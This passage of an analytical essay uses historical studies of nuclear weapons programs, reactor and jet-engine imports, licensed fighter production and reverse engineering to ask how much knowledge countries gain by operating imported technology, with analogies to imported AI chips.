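Collective knowledge is the hardest kind to get from a product. Chip designers learn from colleagues, over several projects, which simulation results to distrust and when a design is ready to go to the foundry. Cluster operators have their own community, which includes the supplier's support engineers and shares a sense of what is normal and what is alarming. Years of operation can make someone a full member of that community without bringing them any closer to the designers' community. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins insists on keeping the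 three kinds of tacit knowledge separate, which is useful for imported hardware because operators' chances of acquiring each kind differ so much.

### MacKenzie and Spinardi on nuclear weapons

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that nuclear weapons could be "uninvented." They disagreed with the common claim that disarmament can never be permanent because the knowledge will always exist. They argued that documents and textbooks would survive, but tacit knowledge would die with the designers if they trained no successors. After a gap of perhaps two generations, a country that wanted the bomb again would have to go through something like the original invention.

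Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, quotes two sociologists who define tacit knowledge as "knowledge that has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". This definition covers all three of Collins's kinds, including secrets and oversights that someone could write down. From it they derived predictions that history could test. If explicit knowledge were enough, a country with the materials and a detailed description could build a weapon by following the description. If tacit knowledge matters, later builders should find the work about as hard as the first ones did, and even a deliberate copy should differ somewhat from the original. The sociologists examined the first weapons project, designers' accounts of their work, and how the ability to build weapons spread.

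The first project was the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996), which reprints the article almost unchanged, describes how badly the laboratory's founders misjudged the task. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join because he thought the bomb would be easy to build once the material was available. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director, thought that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. That autumn, the plan was for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Part of the growth came from a decision to purify material on the site, and most of the rest came from practical engineering problems that nobody had foreseen. The laboratory had started out much like a university physics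 department and became a large organization of specialists.

This shows that knowing the physics was not enough, but not quite that the missing knowledge was tacit. The laboratory may instead have lacked explicit knowledge from metallurgy and other kinds of engineering, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged.

The second kind of evidence comes from interviews with nearly fifty current and former members of the American weapons laboratories. By then designers had computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines and some of the fastest machines in the world, but they described the programs as approximations that only an experienced person could use safely. A prediction within 25 percent of the measured result counted as pretty good. The designers said the work also required judgment, and several called it an art. A new designer with a suitable physics background needed about five years to become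 useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee counted only about fifty good designers in the country in the late 1980s. Another had tried to put everything into a classified textbook and failed because the subject was "too dynamic".

Judgment was also collective. Senior designers reviewed the younger ones' proposals, and by one account about one in twenty reached a test. Production relied on judgment too. Factories reported small scratches and nicks on parts, and designers at one laboratory handled 150 to 200 such reports a month for each weapon system, deciding which blemishes mattered.

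These witnesses had a reason to stress experience. Many opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and a ban was easier to defend if computers could replace tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi replied that the minority who favored a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs.

The third kind of evidence is the record of later programs. The table gives the dates for the first five countries, taken from the chronology MacKenzie reprints.

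| Country | Project began | First test | Contact with members of an earlier design team | Tried to copy an earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No | None known |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | None known | None known |

Every later program in the table took longer than the American one, although its scientists knew from the start that a bomb was possible. The Soviet case is the most striking because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for Moscow, had supplied a detailed description and a diagram of the first American design. Soviet scientists set out to copy it with Stalin's full support and still needed four years. When Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, asked for 70 people, officials wondered why he wanted so many. He eventually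 needed many times that number, and later said that his team had to do all the same calculations and experiments as the Americans.

The British had documents, and more than twenty of their scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Some of these scientists compiled a working manual from memory after the United States ended its cooperation in 1946. Early plans called for the whole British atomic research establishment to have fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952, the program employed more than 5,000 people outside its industrial workforce, over 1,000 of them on weapons. The British team wanted the security of copying a proven design, but ended up changing it.

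However, the time each program took is a poor measure of how much the missing skills mattered. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), a newspaper summary of their argument, Mackenzie and Spinardi mention the massive effort of producing plutonium in a country devastated by war. In Britain, other parts of the government were slow to release skilled staff. In their longer article, they say the record can't show how many months or years it takes to design a weapon, because nearly every program had to produce its own fissile material at the same time.

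Cleared staff at the American laboratory at Livermore, founded in 1952, could see the written results from Los Alamos, but the laboratory's first two tests failed embarrassingly. Dennis presents this as a case of missing tacit knowledge. But Livermore had deliberately tried something different from Los Alamos, and new approaches fail for many reasons. Foreign programs, which had less help, all seem to have succeeded at their first test. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that this counts against a strong version of their view that weapons design depends on tacit knowledge.

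Iraq's program is the closest case to importing hardware. Iraq spent heavily from the 1970s on and bought much of its equipment from Western companies, along with computer programs and published research. International inspectors who examined the program after the 1991 Gulf War called a shortage of skilled people its great weakness. The Iraqis needed time just to learn to use what they had bought. Other things also slowed the program, including an Israeli air raid on a reactor in 1981 and foreign governments' interception of purchases. Because the equipment was for development and production, Iraq was more like a Chinese chip factory with imported tools than a company running GPUs.

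MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that tacit knowledge was important, but gave three reasons not to exaggerate its role. Later builders know that the task is possible, they can draw on related skills in fields such as civil nuclear power, and someone content with a crude weapon might avoid much of the work. People who study disarmament still use their idea. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) includes the erosion of tacit knowledge in its framework as one of the things that make disarmament harder to reverse.

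### Objections

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory began a secret project, the Nth Country Experiment, to find out whether a small country could design a nuclear weapon without help. It gave the task to three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons and had access only to unclassified material. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) recounts that they worked part-time for three years, starting in the university library, and submitted a design in 1967. A weapons designer eventually told them it would have produced an explosion on the order of Hiroshima's. If three beginners could do this, the judgment of fifty veterans looks much less essential.

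The experiment is good evidence that outsiders can reach a credible design from public sources, but weaker evidence that they can do without other people's experience. When the three wanted to know how a test would turn out, they sent a description through an intermediary to anonymous bomb designers, who calculated the result and sent it back. An isolated country would have had nobody to ask. Nobody manufactured the device, so the experiment did not address the practical problems that had greatly expanded the staff at Los Alamos. The veterans MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed, however, worked mostly on sophisticated weapons, where small errors matter more than in a basic design.

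Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, takes a transactional view of tacit knowledge. He argues that it depends on the exchange between particular people, and so on what each side already knows and is trying to do, and he objects to treating it as a fixed stock in experts' heads. The same page of instructions may be complete for one reader and useless to another. MacKenzie and Spinardi had conceded something similar when they allowed that recipients from a similar technical culture could fill the gaps in written instructions. For AI hardware, the value of access therefore depends heavily on who has it. A chip designer who studies an H200's behavior under load may recognize the reason for it, while a cloud company's staff see only a performance figure to work around. The tacit-knowledge barrier also shrinks as Chinese designers gain experience of their own, whatever they import.

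R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer and policy scholar, examined the history of gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in twenty countries. In 2014 he reported that small teams with modest resources had often succeeded with little foreign help. If tacit knowledge had been a serious barrier, one would expect most of them to have failed or recruited foreign experts. Carrigan had already found that successful nuclear programs almost never relied on recruited foreigners, though they usually sent some of their first scientists abroad for training and then brought them home. She gives Iran as an example of learning without a teacher. Many of its early centrifuges destroyed themselves until engineers traced the fault to how technicians handled parts during assembly. Iran lost a number of machines and probably some weeks.

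Kemp's finding is evidence against the claim that tacit knowledge can only come from people who already have it. It is weaker evidence against the claim that builders need it, because the Iranian engineers did acquire it, by trial and error. Dennis similarly calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower", which makes a program fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. The Iranian engineers learned by building centrifuges, and nobody has suggested that they could have learned the same things by running someone else's.

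In 2012 the political scientist Jacques Hymans observed that weapons projects begun after about 1970 took much longer than earlier ones and failed more often, even though information and equipment had become easier to get. He put this down largely to management. He argued that projects moved quickly when political leaders respected their scientists' professional standards and left them alone, and that good people lost heart or left when leaders interfered. If he is right, a skilled program may still be slow because it is badly managed. Iraq fits his account at least as well as it fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's. The progress of Chinese accelerators also depends on money, management and equipment, so its speed is weak evidence of how much their makers learned from Nvidia's.

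### What carries over to chips

These studies all concern people who were trying to make something, so they are only indirect evidence about a company that runs hardware it has bought. Still, copying the American weapon was hard for Soviet scientists even with a detailed description of it, and for the British even with colleagues who had helped build it. The operator of an AI cluster has neither the chip's drawings nor colleagues who helped build it, so it will probably learn less about building the chip than they did about building the bomb.

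Makers also build much of their skill into the product so that users can manage without it. Early builders of cyclotrons, machines that accelerate atomic particles, usually needed one of the students of the inventor, Ernest Lawrence, but laboratories can now buy an accelerator. PCR, the standard method for copying DNA, at first worked only for technicians with what Dennis calls "golden hands", and now it takes some training on a machine. Nvidia's customers can likewise use its chips without the skill that went into them, so they have no occasion to acquire it. A large cluster, like the Hungarian bulb machine, is less finished than a chip, and its operators have to supply much more of the skill themselves.

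The biggest difference between weapons and chips is in testing. Weapons designers depended on judgment partly because full tests were few, expensive and politically sensitive. They could not place instruments where they most wanted measurements, and a successful test did not prove that their explanation of it was correct. Chip factories test every die, usually more than once, and can compare this week's wafers with last week's. A chipmaker can therefore rebuild missing knowledge by trial and error far more quickly than a weapons laboratory could. To do so, it needs the equipment and enough wafers to learn from, and export controls on chipmaking equipment limit both.

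Chip designers wait longer for results because a new design takes months to come back from the foundry. Meanwhile they rely on simulation, much as weapons designers did. But the foundry bases their simulation models on measurements of a great many wafers. By supplying these models, the foundry does for its customers roughly what the anonymous calculators did for the three physicists at Livermore.

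In another respect, the weapons record probably understates how hard chips are to make. A weapons program can succeed with a handful of working devices at almost any cost, while an accelerator maker needs hundreds of thousands at a cost customers will pay, so production know-how matters more. But the American designers said that judgment mattered most for weapons with very little margin for error, and that older, larger designs were forgiving. A Chinese company making a less ambitious accelerator on a mature process may likewise need less inherited skill than one trying to match the H200.

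Knowing that something can be built also helps a country build it. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare this to a child who keeps trying to ride a bicycle after a few falls because older siblings can ride. Britain's 1952 test persuaded people in France that a country other than a superpower could build the bomb. Chinese chipmakers get this encouragement from Nvidia's product announcements, and an imported chip adds only the chance to check whether the published performance is real.

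The history of nuclear weapons offers no parallel to long use, however, because weapons are kept in storage. AI accelerators run by the thousands, day and night, for years, and their owners collect records of wear and failure. Design documents like those Fuchs stole could not include such records, because designers do not have them when they finish the drawings.

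## Learning by using imported reactors and aircraft

Learning by using is the knowledge about a product that comes only from operating it for a long time, and it draws on records of wear and failure. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg introduced the idea in *Learning by using* (1983), a chapter of his book *Inside the Black Box*. He argued that economists had overlooked it and that it was probably becoming more important in high-technology economies. In the chapter, he focused less on great inventions than on the minor improvements that determine how much an invention eventually adds to productivity.

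Economists already had a theory of learning by doing, the improvement in skill and fall in cost that come from producing something repeatedly. Its classic statement, *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (Arrow, 1962), draws on the case of the Horndal ironworks in Sweden. Horndal had no new investment for 15 years, yet its output per hour of labor rose by almost 2% a year, apparently through experience alone. This kind of learning comes from making the iron, so a customer could use the iron for decades without learning to smelt it.

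Producers can also lose what they have learned. The economist Benkard studied production of Lockheed's L-1011 airliner and found that the company's production experience faded over time and only partly carried over from one version of the aircraft to the next. If Lockheed could lose some of its skill at building aircraft efficiently, an airline is unlikely to have gained that skill by flying them.

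Rosenberg thought that using a machine led to two kinds of improvement. Operators may find better ways of running and maintaining the same machine, or their experience may show a designer how to improve the next one. An importing country can keep the first kind for itself, but it benefits from the second only if someone there can design such machines.

### What airlines learned from their engines

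Airlines once removed each jet engine for overhaul after a fixed number of hours, however well it was running. Nelson (1979), in *An Approach to the Life-Cycle Analysis of Aircraft Turbine Engines*, a RAND Corporation note for the US Air Force, described how they had moved away from this. Mechanics now left an engine on the wing as long as it showed no sign of trouble. They inspected it with optical probes and X-rays, tested its oil, and tracked the hours on each critical part. Flight crews recorded its performance, and analysts checked those records for trends. A data center operator does much the same when it logs temperatures and replaces a failing module before the failure interrupts a training run.

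The benefits took years to arrive. Commercial engines needed five to seven years in service to mature, and the cost of owning one peaked at two to three times its later steady level. Even then, the airlines were not sure they had found the best interval between shop visits. Several officials told Nelson they might have extended it too far too fast, because engines that stayed on the wing longer needed more new parts when they reached the shop.

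Rosenberg's best-known evidence is a chart of engine maintenance costs, including those of Pratt & Whitney's JT3D, an engine from the early jet age. After a decade in service, maintenance cost about 30% of what it had at first. Scholars who cite the chart disagree about why. Von Hippel (1994), in *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*, writes that users had learned to do the work better. Mukoyama (2003), in *A Theory of Technology Diffusion*, writes that the engines had become more reliable, mainly because their makers kept improving them. Both probably happened, but the difference matters to an importer, because an airline that simply installed improved parts from Pratt & Whitney would have had lower costs without learning much.

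Financial incentives also affected overhaul intervals. Kennet (1993), in *Did Deregulation Affect Aircraft Engine Maintenance?*, found that American airlines ran their engines longer between overhauls after the government deregulated the industry in 1978, with no rise in in-flight engine shutdowns. Some of what looks like learning may therefore have been airlines using knowledge they already had, once they had a reason to. Operating costs also fell because the aircraft changed. Rosenberg and Thompson, in *Technological Change and Productivity Growth in the Air Transport Industry*, a NASA memorandum, attribute the steady decline in cost per passenger mile to successive designs that carried more people faster.

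The manufacturers depended on information from the operators. Nelson gives the example of the US Navy's F-14 fighter, whose engine designers had assumed a certain pattern of throttle movements on each mission. Recordings from real flights showed a much rougher pattern, and one compressor disk that they had expected to last 4,000 hours had a life of about 1,400. Neither the armed services nor the manufacturers had known how pilots really used the engines. Most American monitoring systems recorded a few seconds at a time for mechanics, so they didn't help designers much. The British recorded continuously on some aircraft, which gave designers the data they needed.

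Turning such information into a better engine was expensive. According to Nelson, improving a military engine already in service could cost as much as developing it up to its first qualification. The manufacturer's engineers did this work, using the company's test equipment and knowledge of the original design. Kennet got his engine histories from Pratt & Whitney, which suggests that much of the airlines' experience ended up with the manufacturer.

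### Users know needs, and makers know solutions

Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, explains this division of labor by the cost of moving information. He calls information "sticky" when it is expensive to transfer to a new place in a form that people there can use. The cost depends on the recipient as well as the information, and it rises if the supplier charges for access. He cites a study of 26 international technology transfers in which both sides cooperated fully. Passing on the know-how accounted for an average of 19% of a project's cost, and as much as 59%.

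Users start out with information about what they need, while makers have the information about how to produce it. Both kinds can be hard to transfer, so problem-solving tends to move back and forth, with each side sending the other something simpler than what it knows. For example, an artist who wants paint of an exact shade of green can specify the color precisely but could hardly explain the creative process behind the choice. The manufacturer sends back a tube of the right green without its chemists' knowledge, so the artist could order a hundred colors this way and never learn to make paint.

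von Hippel and Tyre (1995), in *How "Learning by Doing" is Done*, watched the process in factories. They studied two new machines for attaching chips to circuit boards, which a large computer company had developed for its own plants. Users had run into 27 problems serious enough to repair, and 22 of them had surprised everyone. One machine located parts with a camera and sometimes failed for no obvious reason. Engineers came from the development laboratory and found that it could not see the metal patterns on light yellow boards. The factory's staff had always known that some boards were yellow, but the samples they had sent to the laboratory were green, and it had not occurred to anyone to ask.

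Factory staff were the first to notice all 22 problems. They typically reported that the machine failed under certain conditions and needed fixing, and the developers then had to find out why. The sample is small, and both sides worked for the same company, so cooperation was presumably easier than between an airline and a foreign engine maker. But the cases are a good illustration of how people learn from use, with users discovering that something is wrong and developers learning why and improving the next machine.

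This is a problem for countries that hope to learn from imports. When a Chinese airline reports a recurring fault to an American engine maker, the report helps improve the American engine, just as a careful bug report from an operator of Nvidia's hardware helps improve Nvidia's products. Domestic makers benefit only if users bring their needs to them as well.

### South Korea's reactors

South Korea's nuclear program is the most useful test of Rosenberg's idea because one country tried several ways of buying the same kind of machine. Westinghouse, an American reactor maker, built the first plant, Kori 1, for the state utility, Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO). Under the turnkey contract, Westinghouse ran the whole project and handed over a finished plant, which entered service in 1978. Two more turnkey reactors followed in 1983, one of them Canadian.

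The American task force of 1976 had put turnkey factories near the top of its ranking, but it meant factories that make the product the buyer wants to learn about, whereas a reactor makes electricity. From Kori 1, Korean staff learned how to run, refuel and maintain a nuclear plant, and Korean building firms learned to work to nuclear standards, but they did not learn the reasons behind Westinghouse's design.

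KEPCO then bought the reactor, the turbine and the engineering services separately and managed construction itself. This taught Korean companies more about building plants and supplying parts, though foreign companies still did the main design work. By April 1987 KEPCO had six commercial reactors in operation and nine years of experience, but Korea still could not design a reactor.

That month the Koreans signed contracts for two more reactors, Yonggwang 3 and 4, on quite different terms. Korean companies were the main contractors and the foreign firms worked under them. Combustion Engineering, an American competitor of Westinghouse, agreed to supply design documents and computer codes, train Korean engineers, and let them take part in designing the reactors. The American reactor market had collapsed by then, so Combustion Engineering had strong reasons to accept terms a busier company might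 have refused.

The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute sent several dozen engineers to Combustion Engineering's offices in Windsor, Connecticut, where they worked alongside the Americans before continuing the work at home. The two sides scaled down an American design, System 80, from about 1,300 megawatts to about 1,000. Because the size changed, the Koreans couldn't simply adopt finished drawings. They had to help redo the calculations and work out what else needed to change.

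The table gives rough official figures for the Korean share of each group of plants.

| Reactors | Entered service | Arrangement | Korean share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kori 1 and 2, Wolsong 1 | 1978–1983 | Turnkey | About 10% |
| Kori 3 and 4, Yonggwang 1 and 2, Ulchin 1 and 2 | 1985–1989 | Separate contracts, managed by KEPCO | 30–40% |
| Yonggwang 3 and 4 | 1995–1996 | Joint design with Combustion Engineering | About 75% |
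| Ulchin 3 and 4 | 1998–1999 | Korean standard design, developed from Yonggwang 3 and 4 | Nearly 80% |

Local content is an imperfect measure, since a country can supply a lot of concrete and steel without understanding a reactor. Its rise before 1987 reflects manufacturing and construction more than design. Korea's work after Yonggwang is better evidence. Korean engineers turned the smaller reactor into a standard design, now called the OPR-1000, and then developed the larger APR1400. In 2009, 22 years after the joint-design contract, a consortium led by KEPCO, itself a former turnkey customer, won a turnkey contract to build four APR1400s in the United Arab Emirates.

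After the transfer, Korea still bought the main coolant pumps and control systems abroad, and it had no design codes that it owned outright. Korea had been running imported pumps since 1978, but its companies developed their own only through a separate research effort. The first reactor to use domestic pumps and control systems, Shin-Hanul 1, entered commercial service in 2022.

The contract also led to a lawsuit. Westinghouse acquired Combustion Engineering's reactor business in 2000, and in October 2022, while competing with the Koreans for orders in Europe, it sued KEPCO and the subsidiary that runs its reactors. Westinghouse argued that the APR1400 contained its licensed technology, so the Koreans needed American permission to export it. A court in Washington dismissed the suit in September 2023, ruling that a private company couldn't enforce the export rules in question. The two sides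 settled in January 2025 without publishing the terms. Korean newspapers later reported that for every reactor exported, the Korean side would pay Westinghouse $175 million in license fees and buy $650 million in goods and services from it. If so, Korea learned to build reactors under the contract but still has to pay Westinghouse to export them. Nobody could have made such a claim over what Korea learned by running Kori 1.

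### China's jet engines

China has probably used foreign jet engines as intensively as any country that could not make them. In 1973 its state airline began receiving Boeing 707s with JT3D engines, the type in Rosenberg's chart. Chinese engineers tried to copy the engine for a planned airliner, the Y-10, but they built only a few copies, and the airliner never entered service. Chinese airlines later flew thousands of Western engines and learned to overhaul them, often in joint ventures such as the large Zhuhai shop that China Southern Airlines and the German company MTU set up in 2001.

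China's own airliner, the C919, entered service in 2023 with an imported engine, the LEAP-1C, made by a joint venture of America's General Electric and France's Safran. The intended domestic replacement is the CJ-1000A, developed by a state-owned company that dates from 2009 and is now part of the Aero Engine Corporation of China. The company assembled the first CJ-1000A at the end of 2017 and had begun flying it on a test aircraft by 2023, but the engine was still in testing in 2025. In May 2025 the US government suspended export licenses for the C919's engines, then restored them in July, which showed that the program was still exposed to American export controls. Even after certification, the CJ-1000A will need time to mature. If Nelson's figure of five to seven years still holds, an engine that entered service at the end of 2026 would mature in the early 2030s.

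The makers of the CJ-1000A have said little publicly about why it has taken so long, but the history of Chinese military engines suggests some reasons. Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano (2019), in *The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development*, blame political upheaval, too little money and weak support from senior leaders, who cared more about nuclear weapons and missiles. China spent 150 million yuan over 20 years developing one widely used air force engine, about 5% of what a comparable Western program cost. It also had few engine experts. In 2010 the Chinese Academy of Engineering had five specialists in aircraft engines, most of them retired.

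Their main case is the Spey, a British military engine that a factory in Xi'an obtained a license to build in 1975. The factory acquired production machinery and test equipment and sent 400 engineers and workers to Britain for short training, but it agreed to assemble only ten engines, six of them from Rolls-Royce kits. The Chinese expected to take samples apart and copy them, so they saw no need for a long production run. They also kept Rolls-Royce's experts out of the factory and went to their hotels to ask questions. This baffled the British advisers, who thought that people mastered engine building by making engines in series.

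The factory learned useful things about the Spey's technology but little about how to produce the engine. China bought 90 reconditioned Speys in 2001, certified its own version two years later and began serial production only in the late 2000s. According to Cheung and colleagues, the whole effort took nearly three decades, longer than Western or Russian companies take to develop a new generation of engine. From the late 1990s, Chinese officials changed their approach and bought finished Russian engines for immediate use while negotiating for licensed production and joint development.

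China did much better with airframes. Lewis (2014), in *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, told a congressional commission that Western aircraft companies with plants in China had taught workers there to meet Western standards, including those for machining tolerances and weld quality. He also used modern jet engines as his example of what China still struggled to make. Foreign companies taught the Chinese to make parts and assemble aircraft, but neither they nor overhaul work taught anyone how to design the hottest sections of a modern engine. A mechanic learns which turbine blades crack and when to replace them, but not the alloy recipe or casting process, which belong to the blade's supplier.

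### Building the F-16 under license

More than two dozen countries have flown the F-16, an American fighter, and most of them never built one. Egypt has flown it since 1982 and Thailand since 1988, and neither has gone on to design a fighter. Japan and South Korea did more than fly it.

Under a 1991 program, South Korea received 12 F-16s from the American factory, assembled 36 from kits and manufactured 72 under license. The stages were ordered to give Korean workers progressively more of the work. Lockheed Martin, which by then made the F-16, later helped Korea design and develop the T-50, a supersonic training aircraft that first flew in 2002. Korea's own fighter, the KF-21, first flew in 2022. The United States had refused to transfer four of the technologies Korea wanted for it, including an advanced radar, so Korean organizations developed their own.

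Korea has made less progress with fighter engines than with airframes. A Korean company, now called Hanwha Aerospace, has built and overhauled American fighter engines under license since around 1980, yet the KF-21 uses an American-designed engine that Hanwha produces in Korea. After four decades, Korea could manufacture a fighter engine from someone else's drawings but had no proven fighter engine of its own design. Its airframe industry had worked on the T-50 with an American partner that could explain things, but its engine industry had no equivalent project.

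Japan had much more experience when it began working with the F-16. Its companies had already built several American fighters under license, and in 1988 Japan and the United States agreed to develop a new one, the F-2, from the F-16. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries led the work. The United States withheld the flight-control source code, so Japanese engineers wrote their own software. The F-2 first flew in 1995, and Japan built fewer than a hundred at a far higher price than an F-16. This was poor value by the usual standards of procurement, but part of the price paid for what Japan learned.

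Japan also got further with engines. Its main engine company, IHI, made American engines under license for decades, but it also designed engines for Japan's own trainer and patrol aircraft. In 2018 it tested a powerful fighter engine of its own. IHI had a long series of government-funded design projects, starting with small engines, while Hanwha mostly lacked such projects. Licensed production probably gave both companies good factories, but it did not by itself teach either of them to design engines.

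### Was it the teaching or the money?

In all these cases, people learned to operate the machines well by operating them. Koreans ran reactors competently before they could design one, and Chinese airlines fly and overhaul the same engines as airlines elsewhere. Wherever an importing country later designed a comparable machine, its engineers had first done design work, either with a foreign partner or on smaller projects at home.

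Countries that paid for expensive teaching might have succeeded without it, since they were also spending more on factories, research and universities. They paid for it because they wanted their own industries. South Korea wanted joint design in 1987 because it already meant to build many reactors, and its government had created companies to engineer the plants, make the heavy components and produce the fuel. Japan and Korea wanted fighter industries, while Egypt and Thailand mostly wanted the aircraft.

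The Spey is evidence that teaching without investment achieves little. But a country that invests can build a reactor without first operating an imported one. China connected its first power reactor, Qinshan 1, to the grid in 1991, before it had run any imported power reactors. Its engineers had learned from designing submarine reactors, but they still imported some major components, including the pressure vessel. The reactor was also small and not very advanced.

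Comparing parts of the same machine within one country better separates the effect of teaching from that of enthusiasm and money. Korea's enthusiasm and money for nuclear power covered the whole plant, but the 1987 contract taught some parts of it far more thoroughly than others. By the late 1990s, Korea controlled the reactor's overall design, which the engineers in Windsor had helped to work out. Domestic coolant pumps and control systems took two decades longer, although Korean operators had been maintaining imported ones all along. This suggests that teaching made the difference but doesn't prove it, since pumps may be harder to make or less urgent, especially when a foreign supplier will sell them. The contrast between Korea's airframes and its engines has the same weakness.

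Operating experience helped Korea, but only indirectly. By 1987 KEPCO had staff who had seen six plants break down and recover, and they could tell the designers which valves leaked and which control room layouts confused people. They presumably also asked Combustion Engineering better questions than a first-time buyer would have. In von Hippel's terms, the Koreans already had information about needs and paid for information about solutions. KEPCO could use both because it owned the power stations, paid for the new design and controlled the company that did much of the engineering, whereas Tencent and Huawei have no such common owner.

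## What can be copied from the finished product

A country without a willing teacher can still buy a machine and reverse engineer it, working out from the product how it was designed or made. Companies routinely do this to their competitors' goods, and American trade secret law generally permits it if they obtained the goods honestly.

Engineers who examine a finished product can usually work out what its parts are, what they are made of and how they fit together. The reasons for the design are harder to recover, because the product doesn't show which versions its designers tried and dropped. The manufacturing process, meaning the sequence of operations and settings the factory used, is usually the hardest to recover. For example, a good laboratory can precisely measure the shape of a jet engine's turbine blade and identify the metals in its alloy, and its engineers can probably explain some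 of the cooling holes. They will learn much less about how the foundry cast a hollow blade without cracks, or how many blades it scrapped.

### The Tu-4

The Soviet Tu-4 bomber is probably the most famous copy of a complicated machine. In 1944 three American B-29s made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews and kept the aircraft. Stalin told the designer Andrei Tupolev to set aside his own heavy bomber and copy the B-29, then the most advanced bomber in the world.

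Soviet engineers dismantled one of the three B-29s and kept the others for flight tests and reference. They measured and photographed about 105,000 parts and made 40,000 detailed drawings, according to CBS News. Thousands of people at 900 factories and research institutes worked 12 to 14 hours a day on the project, and failure could have meant exile to Siberia. The first Tu-4 flew on May 19, 1947, about two years after Stalin's order, according to Warfare History Network. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* counts more than 270 in Soviet service by 1950.

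In a report reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982), the CIA later wrote that the Soviets had copied the bomber "in its entirety". This is nearly right for the airframe, but according to Ingenium's *An American in Moscow*, the Tu-4's engines were of Soviet design, with cylinders like those of an American engine that Soviet factories had built under license. The designers also reworked the defensive gun system to take a Soviet 23-millimeter cannon, which had a longer range than the American machine guns.

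Soviet mills rolled aluminum sheet in metric thicknesses, none of which matched the American sheet used for the B-29's skin. A slightly thicker sheet added weight, and a slightly thinner one weakened the structure. To choose a substitute, the engineers needed to know why Boeing had chosen each thickness and which panels had strength to spare, which they could not learn by measuring the aircraft. They had to redo much of the engineering themselves, and officials lowered the required strength margins to avoid redoing more.

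They also had to work out how to make alloys that Soviet industry had never produced. The captured aircraft gave them samples to match but no instructions. They succeeded partly because Soviet factories had made American transport planes and engines under license before the war and tens of thousands of aircraft during it, so the machine they were copying was only somewhat beyond what they could already build.

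By the time many Tu-4s were in service, the B-29 was nearly obsolete. In 1951, Soviet-built jet fighters in Korea forced the Americans to stop daylight B-29 raids. But Tupolev's engineers had learned a great deal from building the Tu-4, and they developed later bombers from it.

### Has copying become harder?

Political scientists have often assumed that latecomers have an advantage because they can use other countries' research without paying for it. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that for advanced weapons this advantage has shrunk a great deal since the early twentieth century. According to the paper, imitation is cheap only if the innovator's know-how spreads fairly easily and the imitator has enough absorptive capacity, which is the ability to recognize, take in and apply outside knowledge. An organization's absorptive capacity depends on the laboratories,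 skilled staff and past projects it already has. The paper argues that growing complexity has made both conditions harder to meet.

A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, the F-22 on 1.7 million and the F-35 on 5.6 million. Parts can interfere with one another, so the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of parts. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, and a defector from such a project could pass on only a fraction of what the team knew.

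Gilli and Gilli also argue that taking a weapon apart teaches less than it once did. A century ago an engineer who dismantled a machine could see how it worked and often how to make it. The subsystems of a modern fighter depend on one another so closely that examiners struggle to understand them separately, and much of its behavior comes from software. Factories have become more specialized too. A spy ring in the US Navy gave the Soviet Union information about making quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to use it. (Moscow then bought suitable machines from Toshiba, a Japanese company, in breach of Western export controls.)

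To test the argument, Gilli and Gilli compared two rising powers. In 1906 Britain commissioned the battleship *Dreadnought*, which outclassed every other warship. Germany had been building modern warships for little more than a decade, and its naval chief, Alfred von Tirpitz, had obstructed German research on turbines. Yet Germany caught up in three to five years. By 1910–11 even German companies without foreign partners were making modern turbines, and Krupp's 6-inch armor plate protected a ship about as well as a British rival's 8-inch plate. The German navy also bought a leading British rangefinder and found that its own performed about as well. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shots and 2.3% of German ones hit their targets.

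China seemed to have a much easier task in copying the American F-22 stealth fighter, which entered service in 2005. Its defense spending had risen about tenfold since 1991, and its companies had many Western partners. Hackers working for China had broken into American systems in 2007, 2009 and 2011, according to a passage of the article quoted in The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023). After Serbian forces shot down an American F-117 stealth aircraft in 1999, Russia and China both studied the wreck closely, according to Gilli and Gilli in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*.

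They nevertheless judged in 2019 that China's stealth fighter, the J-20, was clearly inferior to the F-22, with underpowered engines, problems in its flight control software and a less stealthy shape. The Chinese could learn the shape and coating of the F-117 from the wreck, but not how to keep such an awkward shape in the air. Lockheed's engineers had needed flight control software built on more than twenty years of work to do that. Nor could the Chinese learn from the wreck the careful working habits of a factory where three screws sticking out by less than an eighth of an inch could make an aircraft visible to radar.

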